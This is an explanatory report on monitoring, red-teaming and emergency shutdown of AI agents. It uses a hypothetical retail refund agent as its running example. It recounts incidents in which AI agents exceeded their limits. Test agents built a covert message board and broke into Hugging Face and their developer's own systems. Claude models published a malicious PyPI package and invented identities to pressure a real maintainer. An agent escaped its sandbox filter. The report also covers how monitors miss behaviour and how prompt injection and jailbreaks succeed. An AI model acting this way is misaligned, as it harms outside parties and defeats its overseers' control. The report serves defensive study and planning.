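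How bad this is depends on volume. The retailer would take about a year to reach a million sessions, so the first detector alone would raise around 20 false alarms a week and catch one real attack every five weeks. One employee could check a week's alarms in an afternoon. But after a month of false alarms, the employee may start to dismiss alarms without reading them closely. Anthropic found a similar problem when it checked the tasks it trains its models on. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automated monitors' flags as false positives, and flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

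### Alerting staff or blocking the action

OpenAI's current monitoring has several stages of increasing cost. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how it works:

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. Anything suspicious goes to automated investigators, which use more computing power as a case escalates. They examine the tool calls, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.
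3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after it has surfaced the activity.
4. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. That is sensible when a mistake could do serious harm, but it will also interrupt a good deal of harmless work because the system's precision is imperfect. The two limits add up to an hour, counted from when the system flags the activity, which may be well after the activity began.

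OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The company requires this monitoring for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. On 7 August, after deciding that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring is designed for OpenAI's internal work, and separate safeguards cover customers' use of its released models.

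For its internal cyber evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that intervenes earlier. It looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This can prevent damage that nobody could undo half an hour later. But the classifier has only the evidence available at that moment, whereas an investigator can also look at what the agent did next.

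False alarms also do more harm when each one ends a task. Suppose a blocking classifier is wrong on one harmless tool call in a thousand, and its errors are independent. It would wrongly end about 0.2% of refunds, which take two tool calls each, but about 39% of tasks that take 500 calls. Anthropic can tolerate losing a test run, but when a customer's agent has been working since the morning, it would often be better for the software to pause and ask a person.

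Anthropic also reviews most of its other internal agent use afterwards. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an "auto-review" mode in which another model checks tool calls before they run if they need elevated permissions, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user.

Anthropic had to change its classifier before using it in training. If a model loses reward whenever the classifier flags it, training may teach it to avoid detection rather than stay within its limits. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to judge which design works better. For the refund agent, the retailer could reasonably combine the two designs by checking every payment before it goes out and reviewing order lookups afterwards, since a lookup moves no money.

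### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after a July 2026 incident in which it had received several warnings. During internal cybersecurity tests, its agents left their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and at OpenAI itself. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately but had communicated through an unsanctioned message board they set up on one of OpenAI's internal servers. According to Forlini (2026), the agents posted about 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

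OpenAI's technical report on the incident and the two companies' public statements give the following sequence.

| Date | Signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Tests continue |
| 27 June | A security tool reports scanning of the internal network | Responders trace it to a test and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
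| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the server that held the board | Staff find that someone has gained administrator control, revoke credentials and rebuild the server; tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intrusion | Hugging Face contains it |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
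| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI starts stopping the tests that day |
| 20 July | Credentials found by OpenAI match ones stolen from Hugging Face | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

#### What the responders did not know

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident and decided that testing could resume did not know about the message board or understand why communication between the agents mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Yet a team had seen the board in use in May, and on-call staff had found it on 27 June.

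Without it, the leaders treated the incident as an attack on one server. They closed the known weakness and rebuilt the machine. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. But the repair dealt only with the server, and the agents could still look for new ways to communicate. By 8 July, a day after testing resumed, they had a new message board.

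The rebuild also unintentionally wiped the old board from the live server. OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage, so its investigators could later date the first message to 12 May. But anyone who inspected the new server on 6 July would have found no trace of the messages. An organisation that rebuilds a compromised system should therefore have someone examine the saved copy before it declares the incident over.

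#### How Hugging Face contained the intrusion

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise in its security records. It found the compromise by correlating several signals rather than through a single alarm.

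That was still not especially fast. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the first of the intrusion's roughly 17,600 actions to the early hours of 9 July and the last to the afternoon of 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. Much of the damage came over a weekend. Jeff Brown, a specialist quoted by IANS, notes that the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access in several clusters. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend cover had been a weakness.

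The investigation then slowed because Hugging Face's responders tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, and the suppliers' safeguards wrongly blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. A classifier that reads only the text is unlikely to tell a defender from an attacker in this situation. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own servers, and did in hours what they said would usually take days. They advise other organisations to choose and test such a model before they need it. Running it in-house also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.

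#### From the last alert to the cause

OpenAI's security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) notes that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder might be able to use such credentials to interfere with the monitor, so organisations should store them where the monitored systems cannot reach them.

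Even then, OpenAI did not know that it was looking at the Hugging Face intrusion. The link came on 20 July, when responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, but neither company had connected the evidence before they spoke.

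#### Whether better monitoring would have prevented it

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the models in these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, Codex's auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested.

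These results are encouraging, but OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. Testing them on the same incident therefore shows little about how they would handle a different one. Earlier detection alone would also not have been enough. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach and led responders to the right cause, but the test continued.

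Jake Williams, another specialist quoted by IANS, calls OpenAI's conduct "nothing short of negligence", because its security team knew that agents were exploiting the server and did not add monitoring to catch further attempts. That judgement is hard to check independently, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini. The public account of the decisions in May, in June and on 5 July therefore comes from OpenAI.

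On 27 June, there seems to have been no rule for handling strange behaviour that had not yet caused obvious harm. OpenAI is now writing such rules, which will define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must take part, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. IANS likewise advises organisations to decide in advance when unexpected agent behaviour counts as an incident, and its list of triggers includes scanning, unauthorised access and attempts to bypass controls. Under that list, the scanning on 27 June would have been an incident from the start, regardless of how the on-call staff interpreted the message board.

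The retailer could apply the same idea on a smaller scale by treating any refund outside its written policy as an incident and requiring a named manager to check the trace before the agent makes another payment. An employee who receives the alert then doesn't have to decide alone whether an odd £40 refund is worth reporting.

### A false tip to the police

Also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic later disclosed it among the unintended actions it had found in its evaluations and internal use. The company took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

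OpenAI's staff had received alerts and misjudged them. The false tip is a different kind of failure, because little about it would trigger a conventional security alarm. Filling in a web form is normal for an agent with internet access. It crashes no server and requires no stolen credentials, and the text of a tip need not look like an attack. To recognise the problem, a reviewer has to understand that the website belongs to a real police force, that detectives may act on the tip, and that the model has no information about any murder.

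A person reading the full transcript would probably notice this at once, and a capable language model might too, but somebody would have to arrange for one of them to read it. The tip was marked as spam, which made it less likely to waste a detective's time, but nobody could have learned from that label that an AI company's model had sent the tip.

A tool-call rule would have required no such understanding. If the agent's software had let it read web pages but not submit forms, it could not have sent the tip, whatever the model wrote. But this rule would also block many useful tasks that involve submitting a form, such as booking a courier. In October, Anthropic imposed a broader restriction, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

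## Red-teaming guidelines and their limits

The retailer can also red-team its agent, attacking it to find weaknesses before a customer does. Security firms have long done this to ordinary networks, where a tester can usually prove that a vulnerability exists by exploiting it once, and check the fix by trying again. An agent that pays a wrong refund on one attempt in fifty is harder to test, because a single failed attack is very weak evidence that the agent is secure.

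### What to settle before the first attack

A useful guideline requires the testers and the system's owner to agree on seven points in advance. The plan for the refund agent might look like this.

| Point | The retailer's plan |
| --- | --- |
| System boundary | A copy of the whole agent with invented customers; the payment tool records requests but moves no money |
| Attacker's access | A customer, who can write messages and attach files; then a contractor, who can also upload policies |
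| Authorisation | Written consent from the retailer and the model supplier; the payment company and real accounts are off limits |
| Failure | A payment that breaks the refund policy, whatever the agent writes about it |
| Severity | The money an attacker could take before anyone noticed, and the skill and access required |
| Repair | A named engineer for each component, with a deadline that depends on severity |
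| Retest | After every repair, and after any change to the model, prompt, policy store or tools |

The supplier's consent matters because its terms may forbid attacks on its service. The definition of failure needs to be concrete because testers who look for "unsafe behaviour" will disagree about which transcripts show it.

Existing severity scales are only a rough guide. Microsoft publishes one for machine learning with five levels, from critical to informational. A system that takes in sensitive personal data fits the descriptions of both "critical" and "high". The levels also mostly describe the system, so a rude reply and a stolen £100 could get the same rating if they came from the same agent. A sample matrix alongside the scale rates poisoning as unlikely, but AISI, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reported in October 2025 that poisoning may be easier than previously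 believed. An estimate of the possible loss in pounds would be more useful to the retailer.

### The published guides

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025), a taxonomy from March 2025, is most useful for describing the attacker and does not explain how to run a test. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life when they happen. In its terms, whoever forged the returns policy had "resource control", the ability to change material that the model reads while running, and committed an integrity violation.

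OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*, from January 2025, divides red-teaming into tests of the model, the implementation around it, the wider system and its behaviour at run time. A company that rents its model can leave most of the model testing to the supplier, but the other three parts still apply. The guide is broad enough that a small team would have to choose what to skip.

Microsoft's *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from what the system can do and where people use it. It observes that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. In one case, the weakness was an outdated video-processing component, which a conventional security test might have found. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend using automation to test more widely and people to judge what counts as harm. The paper describes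 Microsoft's experience and does not measure how much red-teaming reduces risk.

Newer guidance focuses more on the danger that the test itself creates. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) covers tests of AI for cyber security work. It recommends working out how an agent could misuse its tools and network access, issuing short-lived credentials, and testing emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

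Most of this guidance is voluntary. An international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice document on evaluations in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a framework, also voluntary, for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). AISI hopes its work will inform later standards but does not want to mandate requirements, according to *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but this duty applies to the model's developer, not to a shop that pays to use it.

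### One test, from plan to retest

The following results are invented. The retailer's testers write 60 different attacks for each route into the agent and run each attack five times, for 300 runs per route. All the orders are more than 30 days old, so any payment is a failure.

Customers' messages produce no wrong payments, attached documents produce 12, nine of them from the same two files, and a forged policy in the policy store produces 291. Although the attacker needs a contractor's account, the testers rank the policy store first because one upload affects nearly every later request.

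The engineer responsible for the payment tool adds the 30-day limit to its code, and the owner of the policy store requires a second person to approve each upload. For the retest, the testers place the forged policy in the store themselves to check the payment limit separately from the approval rule. They repeat the old attacks and add new ones the engineers have not seen, because an engineer who knows the exact wording of an attack may block only that wording.

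The model still requests a payment in 288 of the 300 runs with the forged policy, but the tool rejects every request. This counts as a pass under the plan's definition, though the retailer should log the rejected requests as a sign of attack.

The new attacks succeed in six runs. The tool's new check takes the delivery date from the model's request instead of the order database, and the testers have found a way to make the model supply a later date. The repair created this weakness, so nobody could have put it in the original plan. The engineer changes the tool to read the date from the database, and another 300 runs produce no wrong payments.

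### How much 300 clean runs prove

Suppose each run fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with 300 clean runs at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The true failure rate could therefore be about 1%. A handy approximation for $n$ clean runs is $3/n$.

That is a poor result if an attacker can try repeatedly. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

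$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The retailer's runs were not independent either, because it ran each attack five times and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. If $m$ runs share an attack and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ runs are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 runs are worth 100, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 3%. If the testers had run ten attacks 30 times each, the 300 runs would have been worth about 19 and the limit would have been about 15%.

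Even the corrected figure applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. A real attacker watches how the agent responds, keeps what partly works and changes the rest, so the chance of success can rise with each attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect by tailoring attacks to 12 published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

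Attackers may not need much skill to get past a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Universal jailbreaks are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The only feedback the technique needs is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. It triggers a great many flags, so a company that monitors them across a whole account has a chance of noticing the attack.

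### A public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to attack AI agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with AISI among the backers. Nearly 2,000 people competed for prize money by attacking 22 anonymised models across 44 scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent tools and rules to obey, and a participant succeeded by making the agent break a rule, for example by revealing private data or carrying out a forbidden transaction.

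Participants made 1.8 million attempts. Raconteur, which credits the testing to AISI, reports that these produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and that every model was vulnerable. That is about one success in 29 attempts. The average covers both beginners and experts, and includes first guesses as well as polished attacks, so it doesn't give the odds for any particular attacker. Zou and colleagues collected the strongest attacks into a benchmark, and nearly all the agents tested on it broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 queries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, and larger or more capable models were not much more robust.

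Later models have done better on tests of this kind. In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong prompt injections. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower observed rates suggest that some targets resisted nearly every attack while others failed within a few attempts. A retailer needs to know which kind its own agent is but can't learn this from the published average.

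A second Gray Swan competition, with results published in 2026, tested whether agents would follow instructions hidden in material they read, such as emails and documents. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once.

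### When tests reached real systems

The competition kept its attacks inside simulated scenarios, but attacks in several 2026 tests reached real targets. Besides the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, Claude models attacked real organisations and people during tests by Anthropic and by AISI. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into simulated machines and retrieve hidden data.

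| | Anthropic's tests | AISI's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instructions | Told the model it had no access; set no limits on targets | Did not forbid using the internet or deceiving people |
| Safeguards against hacking | Off | Off |
| Runs with unauthorised actions | 7 | 10 of 122 |
| Discovery | Transcript reviews in July and August; earliest run in January | Security alert three days after the first action |

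#### Anthropic's tests

An outside company, Irregular, built the environments for Anthropic's tests. A misunderstanding between the two companies left internet access open, and neither noticed. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

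In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. According to Anthropic, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the security company's systems.

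Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). The newsletter Obsolete reports that OpenAI disclosed the same mistake by Irregular in tests of its models, and that one of those tests led to the hacking of a real target (*The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*). A fault at a shared testing company can evidently affect several developers at once.

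A basic part of any penetration test is a list of the systems that the tester may attack, with their owners' permission. These tests had no such list. Anthropic could authorise attacks on Irregular's simulated machines but not on a stranger's database, and it never stated the limits of the exercise in its prompts to Claude.

#### AISI's test

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope.

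AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed only because the agent sent data through Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic, and triggered a general security alert. Staff then stopped every run within an hour.

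#### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules for any organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic now expects each test to run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. Before starting, they should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. They should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents often look for forbidden routes when the permitted one is broken. The prompt must list permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A live monitor that has been given the limits should end any run that crosses them. Testers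 must discuss any test that needs internet access separately with Anthropic.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls, monitoring during each run and a review of how it designs tests. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

It is uncertain how much difference clearer instructions would have made. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI incident with simulated tools. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually answered, when asked directly, that this would harm someone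 real. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. An instruction in the original prompt might also work better than one in a summary.

Other models may respond better to written limits. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays when it saw signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Written limits are therefore worth having, but they can't be the only barrier. AISI (2026) also concludes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

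When Anthropic tested its new monitors on its own incidents, the live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. A monitor that compares network traffic with a list of permitted addresses would not be misled by the model's reasoning.

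The retailer's test has the same weak point on a smaller scale. If the copied agent can send email and an invented customer's address happens to be real, a stranger will receive an email about a refund. Before the first run, the testers should disconnect the email tool or check that every address is fake.

### Does red-teaming give false reassurance?

In the 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, Feffer and colleagues found that companies used the term "red-teaming" for very different exercises, with little agreement on what to test or disclose. A company could therefore truthfully say it had red-teamed a system after only a brief, mild test.

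Serious testing can also mislead. Anthropic audited its models before release, but the audits did not reveal that they would misbehave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed its most worrying behaviour only during later internal use. It concludes that control should depend more on staged release and live monitoring than on pre-release tests.

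*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that a model's success at a dangerous task sets a lower bound on its abilities. Failure doesn't prove that the model is incapable of the task, because it may have lacked only a better prompt or more time, or it may have recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it noticed the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

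The best reply to this criticism is that red-team attacks find failures nobody thought to list. No checklist for the refund agent would have included a delivery date supplied by the model, because that weakness appeared only when an engineer fixed something else. AISI had not anticipated that an agent would invent people to pressure a maintainer.

A failure found this way can then become a standard test. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how often models attack outsiders, and in September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In an exercise that Anthropic now uses, which has no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models may have recognised that they were in simulations, but developers can still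 try to lower these rates and then retest.

The charge is right that a clean result is weak evidence, and its value depends on who attacked the system, with what access and for how long. Testing is still valuable because any failure it finds is strong evidence and tells the retailer what to repair. The retailer's managers should therefore not accept "passed red-teaming" as a finding, but ask for one like "no wrong payments in 300 runs of 60 attacks, by two testers with a customer's access, on this version of the model". That wording lets readers see that the testers did not try a contractor's account.

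## Stopping an AI system

An agent that had no failures in 300 test runs can still go wrong in its first month of use, and someone at the retailer then has to stop it. In a factory, one switch can shut off every machine, but for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", as Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*. The refund agent runs on the retailer's servers, uses a model on the supplier's servers and pays refunds through a third company. Most of the places where someone could cut it off are also used for other things.

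### From one session to the whole service

An emergency stop can act at many levels, from the power supply of a single chip to the software an agent uses. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that someone other than the system's developer or owner may control the switch at a given level. The main choices for the refund agent are listed below.

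| What the retailer wants to stop | Who can do it | What else stops | What may keep going |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session | Retailer | One customer's complaint | Every other session |
| One user | Retailer | That customer's honest requests | The same person's other accounts |
| One tool, such as payments | Retailer or payment company | All automatic refunds | Conversations and order lookups |
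| The agent's identity, meaning the account and keys it uses | Retailer | Any program that shares those keys | Conversations that need no tools |
| The model endpoint, the address where software reaches the model | Retailer can block it, supplier can close it | Other programs that use the same address | Payments already in a queue |
| The supplier's service | Supplier | Every other customer's system | Copies of the weights elsewhere |

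A narrow stop is better when the retailer knows enough to use one. During the forty wrong payments, switching off the payment tool would have been enough, and the agent could have kept answering questions about deliveries. OpenAI has an even narrower stop for agents that work for long periods. Its monitor can pause one session and ask the user to check it, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

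If the retailer cannot tell which sessions are affected, it has to stop more of them. Feldgoise and colleagues make a similar point about larger incidents. A supplier can deal with a malicious customer by blocking an account or network address, but stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing may require several broad measures and the co-operation of several companies. Whoever gives the order needs to know where the incident comes from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. The retailer can partly prepare for this by keeping out-of-hours numbers for its supplier and payment company.

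The last resort is to cut the power. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), one reason is that large models run in data centres around the world, which are built to keep working when one part fails. The company that runs the model may not control all of these data centres.

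### Following a halt order

Suppose that at 10:40 on the Monday of the wrong refunds, the retailer's operations manager decides to stop the agent completely. The software has to authenticate the command, send it to every server, cancel running jobs, revoke credentials, clear the queues, switch to a fallback and confirm that the agent has stopped, and any of these steps can fail.

#### Authenticating and spreading the order

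If stop orders are not authenticated, a fraudster or a sacked employee could close the refund desk with one message. But if the check is too strict, nobody can stop the agent while the only authorised manager is on a flight, or while an intruder has disabled the company's login system. One workable compromise is to let any of several on-call staff stop the agent alone but require two people to restart it. Each order should carry a signature, a time and a number that works only once, so that nobody can record the order and send it again later. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so the agent must not be able to read, change or call the switch.

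The order then has to reach every server that runs the agent. A controller can send each server a stop message, but a server that is briefly offline will miss the message and carry on when it reconnects. A more robust design requires every server to get permission before it continues.

OpenAI uses this second design for its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system of that name that tracks model jobs and can stop them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitor stops a job by sending the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. If Control Room breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service is back.

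Nitzberg proposes a similar design for hardware, in which a chip stops working unless it receives a message every minute. In both designs, a fault in the control system also stops healthy jobs. A retailer can manage for a morning without automatic refunds, so refusing by default suits it. A hospital that uses AI to sort emergency calls would need a backup before it could choose the same default.

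A permission check only helps if every copy of the agent must pass through it. A developer may have started a second copy on a test server and forgotten it, and that copy may still have a working payment key.

#### Ending work already under way

If a session is cancelled after the payment company has sent the £40 refund but before the agent's server has recorded it, the software may pay again after the restart. Programmers prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment company ignores the second request.

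The agent may also have passed some of its work to sub-agents, such as one that writes to couriers. Sub-agents run in their own sessions, and stopping the first session will not stop them unless the software recorded which task they belong to, which it can do with the shared trace ID. Ordinary programs that the agent has launched are harder to stop because they no longer need the model. Control Room cuts off a job's model output, but a script that the agent has already started might keep running.

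This is one reason to revoke credentials as well. Many systems use access tokens, signed passes that a tool can verify without contacting the system that issued them. Disabling the agent's account prevents new tokens but leaves the old ones valid until they expire. A one-hour token issued at 10:39 would still work at 11:30, nearly an hour after the halt order. The retailer can use tokens that last five minutes, or make the payment tool check a list of cancelled tokens before every payment. It should also give the agent its own payment key, because revoking a key shared with the shop's checkout would stop sales too.

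Queues and scheduled jobs can cause further harm after staff stop an AI agent. For example, the software may hold refunds to foreign cards and send them in a batch at 02:00. The batch program then pays any refunds the agent has already queued. Staff should move these refunds to a separate store instead of deleting them, because some are owed to honest customers and the rest are evidence.

#### Switching to the fallback and confirming

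If people handle refunds while the agent is stopped, the retailer will need about 30 of them on eight-hour shifts. It receives 20,000 requests a week, or about 2,860 a day, which would take 238 hours at five minutes each. A retailer that replaced its refund staff with an agent won't have that many people. It could instead let customers submit claims through a simple form, tell them to expect a delay and deal with urgent cases first. A second agent is a poor fallback if it uses the same supplier, which may be having an outage, or the same policy store, which still contains the forgery. An earlier version of the agent may be a better choice if the retailer knows that it is sound.

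Finally, someone has to confirm that the agent has stopped, preferably without relying on the agent's own software. The retailer can send a test request, which should fail, and ask the payment company whether any refunds have gone out since the order to stop. A status page that shows "stopped" may mean only that the controller sent that order.

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, its publisher cannot stop their copies. If the retailer ran an open model, the retailer could stop its own copy, but the publisher could not. Taking down the download page only prevents new downloads. A developer also cannot stop copies of a closed model if someone steals the weights.

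### How much happens before the halt

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, gives 35 seconds as the time between an order to stop or pause a research job and the end of the model's output. This excludes the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. Research jobs include training, evaluation and data processing. Systems that serve OpenAI's customers have a different design and their own emergency procedures.

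According to 凤凰网, the delay occurs because servers cache each permission for a short time instead of checking with Control Room on every request. A cancelled job can therefore continue until the cached permission expires. OpenAI is trying to make the halt immediate.

For most incidents, the time before the order matters much more. Let $s$ be the number of sessions, $r$ the number of actions each takes per minute, and $t_a$, $t_d$ and $t_h$ the minutes needed to raise an alert, decide and halt. The number of actions before the system stops is

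$$N = s\,r\,(t_a + t_d + t_h)$$

Suppose an attack on the retailer produces 200 refund sessions at once, each taking 10 actions a minute. With OpenAI's internal limits of 30 minutes to issue an alert and 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, plus 35 seconds to halt,

$$N = 200 \times 10 \times (30 + 30 + 0.58) \approx 121{,}000$$

The halt accounts for about 1% of the time and 1,200 of the actions. Any actions the agents took before the monitor flagged them would add to the total.

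The same formula shows where an improvement would help most.

| Change | Minutes until the stop | Actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.6 | 121,000 |
| The halt becomes instant | 60 | 120,000 |
| Staff decide within 5 minutes | 35.6 | 71,000 |
| The alert pauses the agent and staff decide afterwards | 30.6 | 61,000 |
| A fixed rule detects the problem in 1 minute and stops the agent | 1.6 | 3,200 |

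In September, OpenAI told members of Congress that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment. Removing the human decision saves half the time here, but false alarms then interrupt honest customers.

A spending limit works even if nobody notices the attack. If half of the 121,000 actions were £40 payments, the retailer would lose about £2.4 million. Its ordinary refunds come to roughly £5,000 an hour, so a limit of £15,000 an hour in the payment tool would rarely block them. The limit would cut the possible loss from this attack by about 99%.

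The 1% share applies only if the switch works. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the network filter around its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and began sending questions to a chatbot on the internet. Stan reports that an alert followed about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

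The total is roughly 162 minutes, including 147 after a person had seen the alert, so faster detection would have saved at most about 15 minutes. At the retailer's rate, the agents would have taken about 324,000 actions in the full period. A rehearsal might have revealed that the automatic stop was broken.

### How fast organisations think they can stop

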